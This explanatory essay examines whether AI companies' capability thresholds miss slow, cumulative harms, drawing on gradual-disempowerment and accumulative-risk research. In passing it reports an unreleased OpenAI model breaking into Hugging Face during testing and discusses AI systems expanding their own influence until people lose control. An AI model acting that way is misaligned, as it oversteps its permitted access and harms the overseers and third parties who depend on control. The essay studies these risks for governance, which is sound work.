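# Do AI capability thresholds miss slow, cumulative harms to society?

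## How capability thresholds work and which harms they are built to catch

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company sets out which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it will do about the results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first proposed such policies in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company later wrote to meet legal requirements. Anthropic published a policy that September, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December.

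These documents are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In an if-then commitment, a company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, defences against misuse will be in place before the public can use it. Critics of this approach worry about harms that have no such trigger because they are spread thinly over many people or build up over years. How justified this worry is depends partly on how a company decides what deserves a threshold.

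### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Developers set capability thresholds by starting with a harm and working back to a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI fears a rise in terror attacks with known biological or chemical agents. Its staff write a threat model, which describes a path from an AI system's ability, through an actor or a failure, to a specific harm. In this case, the AI system gives a small group without state backing the expertise it lacks. The staff then use the threat model to identify the ability that would make the harm likely. An AI system reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice (someone with basic technical training in a relevant field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do with unlimited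 use of 2021's tools. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved. In general, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

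Evaluators then test whether the model gives out sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquisition, magnification and formulation to release. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. Automated tests run on every model the framework covers, and a score fixed in advance signals that a threshold may be near. Slower studies by human experts or in laboratories check what the automated tests indicate. All of these are proxies, because they measure an ability that an attack would need rather than the attack itself. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

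If the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or restricting access to trusted customers. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and its written rule is to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

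In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached Critical, the upper threshold, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. By then the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. Astra was only part of the reason, as another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Still, the threshold seems to have helped change what OpenAI did, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

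The committee reviews a model or a particular deployment of one. It also looks at other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, to establish the baseline risk for the decision in hand. But the procedure has no step for adding up the effects of many models that each stay below the thresholds, and this matters a good deal for slow harms.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of threshold

Writers on this subject often conflate diffuse and cumulative harms. A diffuse harm is spread over so many people or institutions that no single case looks severe, while a cumulative harm becomes serious through repetition, build-up or interaction over time. If an AI billing system overcharges a hundred million customers by two dollars each, just once, the harm is diffuse but does not build up. If the radiologists at one hospital read fewer scans themselves every year, until none of them can spot the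 software's mistakes, the harm is cumulative but confined to that hospital. Most of the harms at issue in this debate are both, but a remedy for one property may do nothing about the other. Better statistics, for example, would reveal the overcharging but would not restore the radiologists' skill.

Structural risks arise from how AI changes incentives and relations among actors, and they require no accident or misuse. For example, each firm in an industry may automate a decision because its rivals have. Such risks fit awkwardly into a threat model, which needs a specific actor or failure that leads to the harm, because every actor involved may be behaving sensibly.

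A capability threshold also differs from a risk threshold, which limits the acceptable probability and size of harm, whatever capability produces it. An invented example is "no more than one chance in ten thousand per year of an event that kills a thousand people". In principle, a company could set the acceptable risk first and then work out which abilities would exceed it, but in practice the probability is the hard part. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, given below, includes a size but no probability, so it is at best half of a risk threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does commit to weighing the scale and probability of the risk that remains after safeguards, and to deploying only within "acceptable levels", but it gives no number for the probability it would accept. The distinction matters somewhat in practice for slow harms, because a risk threshold could count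 them without anyone having to say which ability of which model was responsible.

"Systemic risk" has two meanings. In research on complex systems, it is the risk of failure spreading through connected systems, as when one bank's collapse causes its lenders to fail. This includes an error that spreads from one bank's software to the next, whatever model produced it. In the EU AI Act, the term means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model that could help build a weapon may pose this kind of risk even if no failure spreads between systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the term in a legal sense and broadens it to include what Californian law calls catastrophic risk.

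### How OpenAI chooses what to track

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI is doing so because the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. Astra's cyber capability and the Hugging Face break-in prompted the decision, and neither has much to do with slow harm.

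The version of 15 April 2025, which introduced the rules for choosing what to track, appears to be still in force. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, and the company was still applying the existing thresholds when it classified Astra in September. Its practice has changed since that version, however. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers.

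By severe harm OpenAI means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or, alternatively, economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it says it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: one can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
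3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could already bring about the outcome, at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A harm that arrives slowly can still meet the fifth criterion if nobody can undo the damage, because the criterion requires harm to be either instantaneous or irreversible. "Instantaneous" refers only to how quickly harm follows the outcome, so a weapon that takes a year to build can still qualify.

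A capability that fails a criterion gets no threshold and no if-then commitment, though OpenAI may deal with it in other ways. Some go on a list of "research categories", for which the company promises to develop threat models and tests. Others fall to its usage rules and its investigations of misuse, which is where it sent persuasion when it took that category off the list in 2025. (Google DeepMind went the other way that year: Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort what people believe or do at scale.)

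### Three cases

We can apply the criteria to three cases. Case (a) is the biological weapon. In case (b), which is hypothetical, a billion users each lose 300 dollars a year, for example because AI shopping assistants steer them towards slightly more expensive products. Regulators can stop the practice, and the company can repay the money. In case (c), officials and managers hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, until people permanently lose their influence over the institutions that govern them. OpenAI has ruled only on (a), so the columns for (b) and (c) are interpretations of its wording.

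| Criterion | (a) Biological weapon | (b) 300 dollars from each of a billion users | (c) Gradual, irreversible loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met | Met, by assumption | Met, if one accepts the path |
| Measurable | Met, through proxies | Doubtful | Not met at present |
| Severe | Met | Met | Depends on later deaths or losses |
| Net new | Met | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met | Not met | Met, as irremediable |

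Size does not exclude either of the slow cases. In (b), 300 dollars each from a billion people is 300 billion dollars a year, which falls within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That definition sets no minimum loss per person and does not require the damage to come from one event. (By contrast, the figures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in losses, apply to "a single incident".) The severe harm definition also sets no period over which to count losses. At 30 dollars per person a year, the total would take ten years to reach 300 billion, and the wording leaves open whether that would qualify.

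Case (b) arguably falls short of the second and fourth criteria. The size of the loss depends on prices, user numbers and business incentives at least as much as on what the model can do, so a capability test would track it only loosely. Subscription traps and targeted advertising were also taking people's money well before 2021. The case clearly fails the fifth criterion, because the loss builds up over a year. A regulator who ended the practice after three months would limit the loss to 75 billion dollars, which the company could then refund.

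A cyberattack that destroys 300 billion dollars' worth of business in an afternoon meets the fifth criterion because the damage is immediate, even though governments and insurers could compensate the victims. It differs from the overcharging in (b) only in speed, since the total harm and the remedy are the same. It seems strained to me to call (b) instantaneous on the grounds that each shopper feels each overcharge at once, because the severe harm is the total, which no shopper feels.

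Although case (c) is slow, taken as a whole it meets the second half of the fifth criterion, because the loss is irreversible by stipulation. But people can reverse the process for most of its course, so a committee reviewing it in any given year might reasonably call it remediable.

The obstacle for (c) is measurement. For the biological weapon, a model that scores higher on the tests is, other things equal, more dangerous. No comparable test exists for human influence over institutions, and one is hard to imagine, because the outcome depends on how much institutions delegate and whether they keep the means to take decisions back. The same model could be harmless in one country's civil service and ruinous in another's. The severity criterion raises a separate difficulty. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so it would count no harm to a population that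 lost all say in its own government but stayed healthy and prosperous.

Two other entries in the framework suggest that measurability matters a great deal in deciding which harms are tracked. Nuclear weapons are about as sudden and severe as a harm can be, but OpenAI moved them to the research list in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The measurability criterion can therefore exclude sudden harms as well as slow ones. AI self-improvement is on the tracked list, even though OpenAI describes its consequences as hard to predict and the danger as indirect, in that research might speed up beyond the company's ability to oversee its own systems. OpenAI could, however, measure how much a model speeds up its own researchers compared with 2024. Evidently an indirect risk can be tracked if somebody finds a usable proxy for it.

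OpenAI has since moved closer to the subject of case (c), though outside the framework. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they favour setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is again a property of the model. It might be relevant to whether a system escapes its developers' control, but a ministry can hand over its decisions to a system of quite ordinary ability. In the current Preparedness Framework, (c) would fit best on the research list, where OpenAI commits to working on threat models and tests before it can set a threshold,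 but it is not among the list's five entries.

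## The case that serious harm can build up without any threshold being crossed

Several researchers described something like case (c) before OpenAI published its five criteria. They argued that many AI systems, each too weak or too harmless to reach a capability threshold, could together do as much damage as one very dangerous system.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the most systematic version of this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline in humanity's prospects from which it cannot recover. Most writers on the subject imagine an abrupt, decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI system seizing the world's resources in pursuit of some innocuous goal. Kasirzadeh accepts that this could happen but adds a second route, the accumulative hypothesis, in which existential risk results from "the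 build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". Together these disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

### How small disruptions could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh takes four stages of systemic risk from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The process starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads through a network, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses across a financial market. It grows as other systems build on the faulty output and enlarge the error, or as its effects feed back and become stronger. Finally, at a critical threshold, a small further push abruptly tips the whole system into a different state, much as a glass shatters under rising pressure.

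A critical threshold here is a tipping point in society rather than a level of model capability. Kasirzadeh leaves the task of locating these thresholds to other work, which she says would need risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and continual monitoring.

Her main scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of global wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot coordinate a response, partly because years of disinformation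 have divided their populations. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

MISTER is arguably not the best illustration of the hypothesis, because its trigger is enormous and sudden. OpenAI already has a capability threshold for cyberattacks, and its biological threshold covers the engineered pathogens also in the scenario. If the safeguards behind those thresholds worked, this collapse might never start, however fragile society had become. A better example would end with an ordinary shock that a healthier society could have absorbed.

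The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh treats financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did no wider damage and gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, the banking system became vulnerable to shocks that it would previously have survived.

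### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience. In every period, disruptions from AI remove 6 points and recovery restores 4. An alarm goes off only if a single event removes 20 points or more, a threshold similar to the "single incident" figures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The society loses a net 2 points per period, so its resilience is gone after 50 periods without the alarm ever going off. If recovery restores 6 points instead, resilience does not decline.

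If recovery restores *r* points per period and *r* is less than 6, resilience runs out after 100 / (6 − *r*) periods.

| Recovery per period | Resilience after 25 periods | Periods until resilience is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 |
| 5.5 | 87.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | Never |

Disruptions are the same size in every row, so studying them alone would not distinguish a society with fifty periods left from a stable one. The argument therefore depends on whether recovery keeps pace with the disruptions.

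A more sensitive alarm would not help much, because one that rang for any loss of 6 points would ring in every period in all four rows. An alarm that tracked resilience itself would do better. Set at 70 points, it would ring after 15 periods in the first row and never in the last.

The example also shows why people might misidentify the cause of a collapse. After 40 periods in the first row, resilience has fallen to 20, and a single 20-point shock then causes a collapse. The alarm goes off only at that point, which is too late. The same shock at the start would have left the society with 80 points, so an inquiry that blamed only the final shock would miss most of what went wrong.

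Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks similar monitoring could reduce accumulative risk from AI, but says researchers still need to work out how to measure the vulnerability of social systems.

She also explains why careful decision-makers might let the damage build up. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that one should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. If a regulator considers one AI deployment at a time, each adds a tiny risk and a sizeable benefit, so the principle favours going ahead, but it probably favours caution if the regulator considers all the deployments together. The principle doesn't determine which scope is right. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mostly uses the narrow scope, since it reviews a particular model or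 deployment.

### Why recovery might fall behind

A polycrisis is a set of harms that interact, so that the whole is worse than the sum of its parts. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause one by damaging society's ability to respond to problems in general. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract, leading to unrest and a weaker state.
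- A series of AI-enabled attacks or accidents could use up the capacity of institutions, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Wealthy people could buy protection from the harms and so have less reason to fix them.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are.

All four reduce recovery in the illustration, which makes the outcome worse. Suppose that each period's recovery is 6 per cent of the remaining resilience. At 100 points, recovery is 6, which keeps the society stable. But if one bad period removes a single extra point, recovery falls to 5.94, and the shortfall from 100 then grows by 6 per cent per period. Resilience is gone in about 80 periods, even though the only extra harm was that one lost point. This is a simple form of Kasirzadeh's compounding stage.

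Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly. He acknowledges effects in the other direction. For example, a dramatic accident could prompt regulation that reduces other harms, and AI could make governments more capable.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a more basic reason to doubt that society would correct itself. They argue that economies, culture and states serve people partly because they need people's participation. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but the systems also have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative to function. That need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. AI could remove this dependence by doing the work and thinking that people now do.

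Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and they have it mainly because firms need their work. If AI systems do that work, wages shrink and consumers have less influence over what firms make. A company that insists on close human oversight might lose business to one that does not. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has argued that corporate and military competition could rush people into giving AI systems decision-making power.

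Culture has also depended on people to carry ideas. A harmful ideology tended to disappear once it ruined the communities that spread it, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas themselves, an ideology no longer needs thriving human followers to survive.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and policed the country with AI systems might need its citizens even less. The oil states suggest that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their people. But they are weak evidence for the larger claim about AI, because human beings still run them and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

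Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check, because a remedy for one can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects their standard of living. But it also gains power over its citizens, because they depend on it for money while it no longer depends on them for revenue. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose influence, and economic growth hides the change. In the extreme outcome, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

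People could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did what its owner asked and scored below every capability threshold. A company that tried to design a test for this harm would run into the same measurement problem as in case (c).

### Harm without a culprit

Most capability thresholds are based on simple threat models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the weapons risk as linear and involving a single agent, meaning that a malicious person uses a capable model and harm follows directly. Other researchers have tried to describe risks that don't fit this pattern.

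*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced many readers to structural risk. Analysts had mostly sorted dangers into misuse and accidents, but some effects fit neither. GovAI's summary of the article gives the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easy to find an enemy's hidden missiles, each side might have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if the software worked perfectly and neither side wanted war.

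In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described two ways humans might lose control. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe. Bales gives the example of a polluting industrial policy that raises GDP without making anyone better off. In Christiano's second scenario, training produces systems with "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, which can cause sudden breakdowns. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's TASRA (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks, sorts dangers by who is accountable for them. The first of its six types is diffusion of responsibility, where many parties contribute to a harm and none is clearly accountable for it.

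Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) studied multi-agent risks, which come from interactions between AI systems or between the parties using them. Chin describes these as cases where nobody can trace the harm to a single agent. Kasirzadeh's example is a market where trading systems react to each other so quickly that prices become unstable. A company could test each system alone and find nothing alarming.

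These accounts differ on the main cause, which is incentives for structural risk and interactions among agents for multi-agent risk. Several of them include competition, which makes the problem hard for one company to solve because holding back its own model would not change its rivals' incentives.

### Would society let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička disputes the idea that society would slide towards disaster without much of a struggle. His main targets are Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that gradual scenarios assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. He also objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios only reinforce the danger, when people who feel threatened by a technology have often organised against it.

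English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI displaces may organise more effectively than earlier workers because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

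In the illustration's terms, Jedlička expects recovery to increase as the damage becomes apparent. Suppose recovery starts at 4 points and rises by 1 for every 10 points of resilience lost. Resilience then falls towards 80, where recovery reaches 6, and levels off. The society ends up worse off but does not collapse.

Jedlička's charge that these two works assume uninterrupted progress seems overstated. The explicit assumption of "no external disruptions" that he quotes comes from other researchers, who modelled AI systems improving themselves. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries along a worsening trend, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that regulation and redistribution could backfire. His criticism about resistance is stronger. Kasirzadeh's scenario has riots but no organised opposition that changes its course. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped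 security forces to make protest much less effective, but they don't examine the struggle that would probably come first.

Still, the historical examples do not prove Jedlička right. He notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and he accepts that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe. People also resist more readily when there is a visible event to react to. OpenAI paused some of its training after one of its models broke into another company, but if a ministry relies slightly more on software each year, there may never be an event that prompts anyone to object.

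The dispute centres on how quickly institutions recover from the disruptions AI causes, and whether they recover more slowly when several coincide, but nobody on either side appears to have measured this. Kasirzadeh says that researchers have yet to validate models of these feedback loops against historical data and experiments. Kulveit and colleagues admit that, for many of the systems they discuss, there is no outside reference point for judging how well those systems serve people.

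They do propose some indicators, including AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would track how much people had handed over to AI, as labour-market statistics already do in part, but a society could hand over a great deal and still be able to take it back. The accumulative hypothesis gives governments a good reason to start measuring resilience, but without recovery rates it does not support a forecast of collapse, and a company could not base an if-then commitment on it.

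### Harms that count without a catastrophe

Many scholars of AI ethics hold that harms spread across many people now, such as discrimination by biased software or constant surveillance, matter whether or not they lead to a collapse. Kasirzadeh describes how far apart these scholars and people who worry about existential risk have been. Geoffrey Hinton, a machine learning pioneer who left Google to warn about existential risk, said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh tries to bring the two camps together by showing that social harms could add up to an existential one. This gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about discrimination, but the reason would disappear if the path to catastrophe turned out to be unlikely.

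Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, start instead from how AI is affecting people, communities and their rights now. They object to treating risk as a property of the model, as do safety engineers, for different reasons. They argue that this gives responsibility to AI companies and technical evaluators and sidelines questions of accountability and remedy. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, which news reports blamed on a "rogue" agent or out-of-control AI. An independent investigation later described several human design decisions that had contributed to it.

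In the stable row of the table, recovery restores 6 points per period, so society as a whole loses nothing, but people still suffer 6 points of harm in every period, or 300 points over 50 periods. If the harm falls mostly on the same group while the recovery benefits everybody else, that group could be ruined even though society's resilience never drops below 100. So the objections about uninterrupted progress and missing recovery rates weaken the prediction of collapse but not the ethical claim.

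This kind of harm also calls for different remedies. If a biased system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person needs an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation. A company could set its capability thresholds as low as it liked and still provide none of these, because the system that made the decision may be quite simple and may have been in use for years.

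## The case for thresholds that can be tested, and the safety engineers' answer

Lower thresholds would not help that borrower, and people who defend if-then commitments mostly accept this. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, made a detailed public case for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He says such commitments suit dangers that people can prevent in advance. When a risk builds up over many fairly small incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch for trouble and react than to promise a safeguard beforehand.

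### Why the trigger has to be testable

Karnofsky's main example is a person with a college education, perhaps 50,000 dollars and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If an AI model could give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer would have to make sure that determined users could not get such advice. It would also have to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone with a copy could remove its refusals. A developer that could do neither would not deploy the model or even store it.

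People who disagree about the future can both accept this promise. Those who think the ability will arrive next year can expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive can expect the promise to require little more than testing. A company that makes the promise also knows what to prepare for. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing their safeguards in time. For a similar purpose, METR proposed in 2023 that companies state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, whether they were prepared to pause, and how others could verify that they kept their word.

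Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed criteria for choosing the triggers. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult, since a company can adopt an easy one straight away. Each trigger had to be described precisely enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For weapons, evaluators might test whether a model can coach an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon.

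No defender sets out the whole argument for leaving slow harms out of these commitments in quite this form, but it seems to rest on four premises:

1. A commitment binds a company only if outsiders can tell when its condition holds.
2. Outsiders can tell this only if there is a concrete threat model and an ability that someone can measure.
3. Slow societal harms have neither at the level of one model, because they depend on how people deploy AI and on what many actors do.
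4. Slow harms leave governments and others time to respond.

### Two tests in 2026

After OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, it limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI restricted a valuable product after it reached a level the company had described in advance, which is roughly what Karnofsky had hoped for. But OpenAI ran the process that decided whether Astra had reached that level, and outsiders knew the result mainly because OpenAI told them. OpenAI also decided which safeguards were good enough.

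Anthropic's policy fared worse. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced an earlier version that kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company released version 3.0, which dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to the policy text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

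*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that Anthropic had a further reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is a problem for defenders of thresholds, because the burden that makes a commitment worth having also gives the company a motive to misjudge its own test results.

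Karnofsky, who supported the rewrite, expected some people to dislike the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. One reader of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In 2024 Karnofsky had written that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the system would eventually need regulation.

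These events don't refute the first premise, but they weaken the case defenders can build on it. A clear trigger did not make Anthropic keep its promise, though it let critics say exactly what the company had dropped. That would have been difficult if Anthropic had only promised to take society's interests seriously. A commitment probably binds a company only if someone else runs or checks the test and the company loses something by abandoning the commitment.

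The step from the first premise to the second is also weaker than it looks. Outsiders can check a promise that depends on a date at least as easily as one that depends on a model's ability. If a company promised to publish, every six months, how often customers overrule its systems, anyone could see whether it had done so. The company wouldn't need a threat model ending in catastrophe to make that promise. To decide what to do about a bad result, however, it would still need some agreed level of harm.

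### Hazards in systems rather than models

Persuasion, the subject of one of Karnofsky's six triggers, is an exception to the claim that slow harms involve no measurable ability. It could do serious damage even if no single conversation did. He proposes comparing the cost of changing one vote through AI with the cost through television advertising or canvassing, using volunteers randomly assigned to one method or the other. This would measure the ability reasonably well, but not the damage to an election, which Karnofsky finds hard to quantify. He is also unsure about the remedy, since a ban on political persuasion might favour people who ignore bans.

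Safety engineers would say that he is looking for the damage in the wrong place. They define a hazard as a state of a whole system, including its operators and the rules they work under, that can lead to a loss. One common way to find hazards is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The earlier example of the hospital whose radiologists read fewer scans themselves every year illustrates its four steps.

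The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states that could lead to those losses. Here the loss is a patient's cancer going untreated, and the hazard is a hospital reporting a scan as clear when a tumour is visible on it.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The software sorts scans into normal and suspicious. Radiologists can overrule it, and managers decide how many scans the radiologists read without it. The managers see how quickly reports go out, but they rarely hear about a missed tumour, which another hospital may find two years later.

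The analysts then go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. For example, a radiologist might fail to overrule a wrong "normal" result, or managers might cut independent reading and keep it low for years.

Finally, they work out why people would act in these ways. Radiologists who rarely read a scan unaided lose the skill to spot the software's mistakes, so they agree with it more often. The managers take the high rate of agreement as evidence that the software is good and cut independent reading again. Nothing has broken, and the software may be as accurate as when the hospital bought it.

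The analysis also suggests a remedy. The hospital could mix 200 old scans with known tumours into each year's work and count how many the radiologists miss without the software's help. The managers could promise in advance that if the number passes 20, two radiologists will read every scan until it falls again. If the radiologists missed 10 in the first year and 24 in the fourth, the fourth year's count would trigger the second reading. This is an if-then commitment about a slow, cumulative harm, and an inspector could check it. Because its trigger is the condition of the hospital, it would work the same way whatever model the software used.

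So the second premise is too narrow, and the third is true only because it specifies "at the level of one model". In a position paper, Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe capability gains that do not come from the model itself. Users can improve a model's results by spending more computing power on each answer, building tools around it, or giving it data that its developer never had. One small open model matched a larger reasoning model in this way. Evaluators who test a model before release may therefore misjudge what people will later do with it. Goemans and colleagues add that very wide use can produce effects that nobody could predict from any one model, such as a subtle flaw that appears everywhere because everyone relies on the same few systems.

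Heidy Khlaaf has made the engineering argument directly against AI companies. Her *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) argues that nobody can establish the safety of a general-purpose model in the abstract. An assessor first has to define the conditions in which a system will operate, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and then look for hazards within them. Khlaaf later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that attention to hypothetical AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction has crowded out discussion of the surveillance and targeting systems that armed forces already use. A model can do harm in those systems without any new dangerous ability, partly through the personal data it holds and the errors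 it makes.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West add a political objection. Societies settled how much risk to accept from nuclear power and other safety-critical systems through public institutions over several decades. They argue that AI companies and allied safety organisations have replaced these methods with looser terms of their own and taken over decisions that belong to the public. The Astra case partly supports this objection, because OpenAI defined the danger, interpreted the evidence and approved the safeguards itself.

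*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) takes a more moderate position. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. Kasirzadeh wants AI governance to borrow from aviation and medicine, where regulators keep monitoring products after approval. She would keep extreme risks on the agenda, alongside failures that people can already measure.

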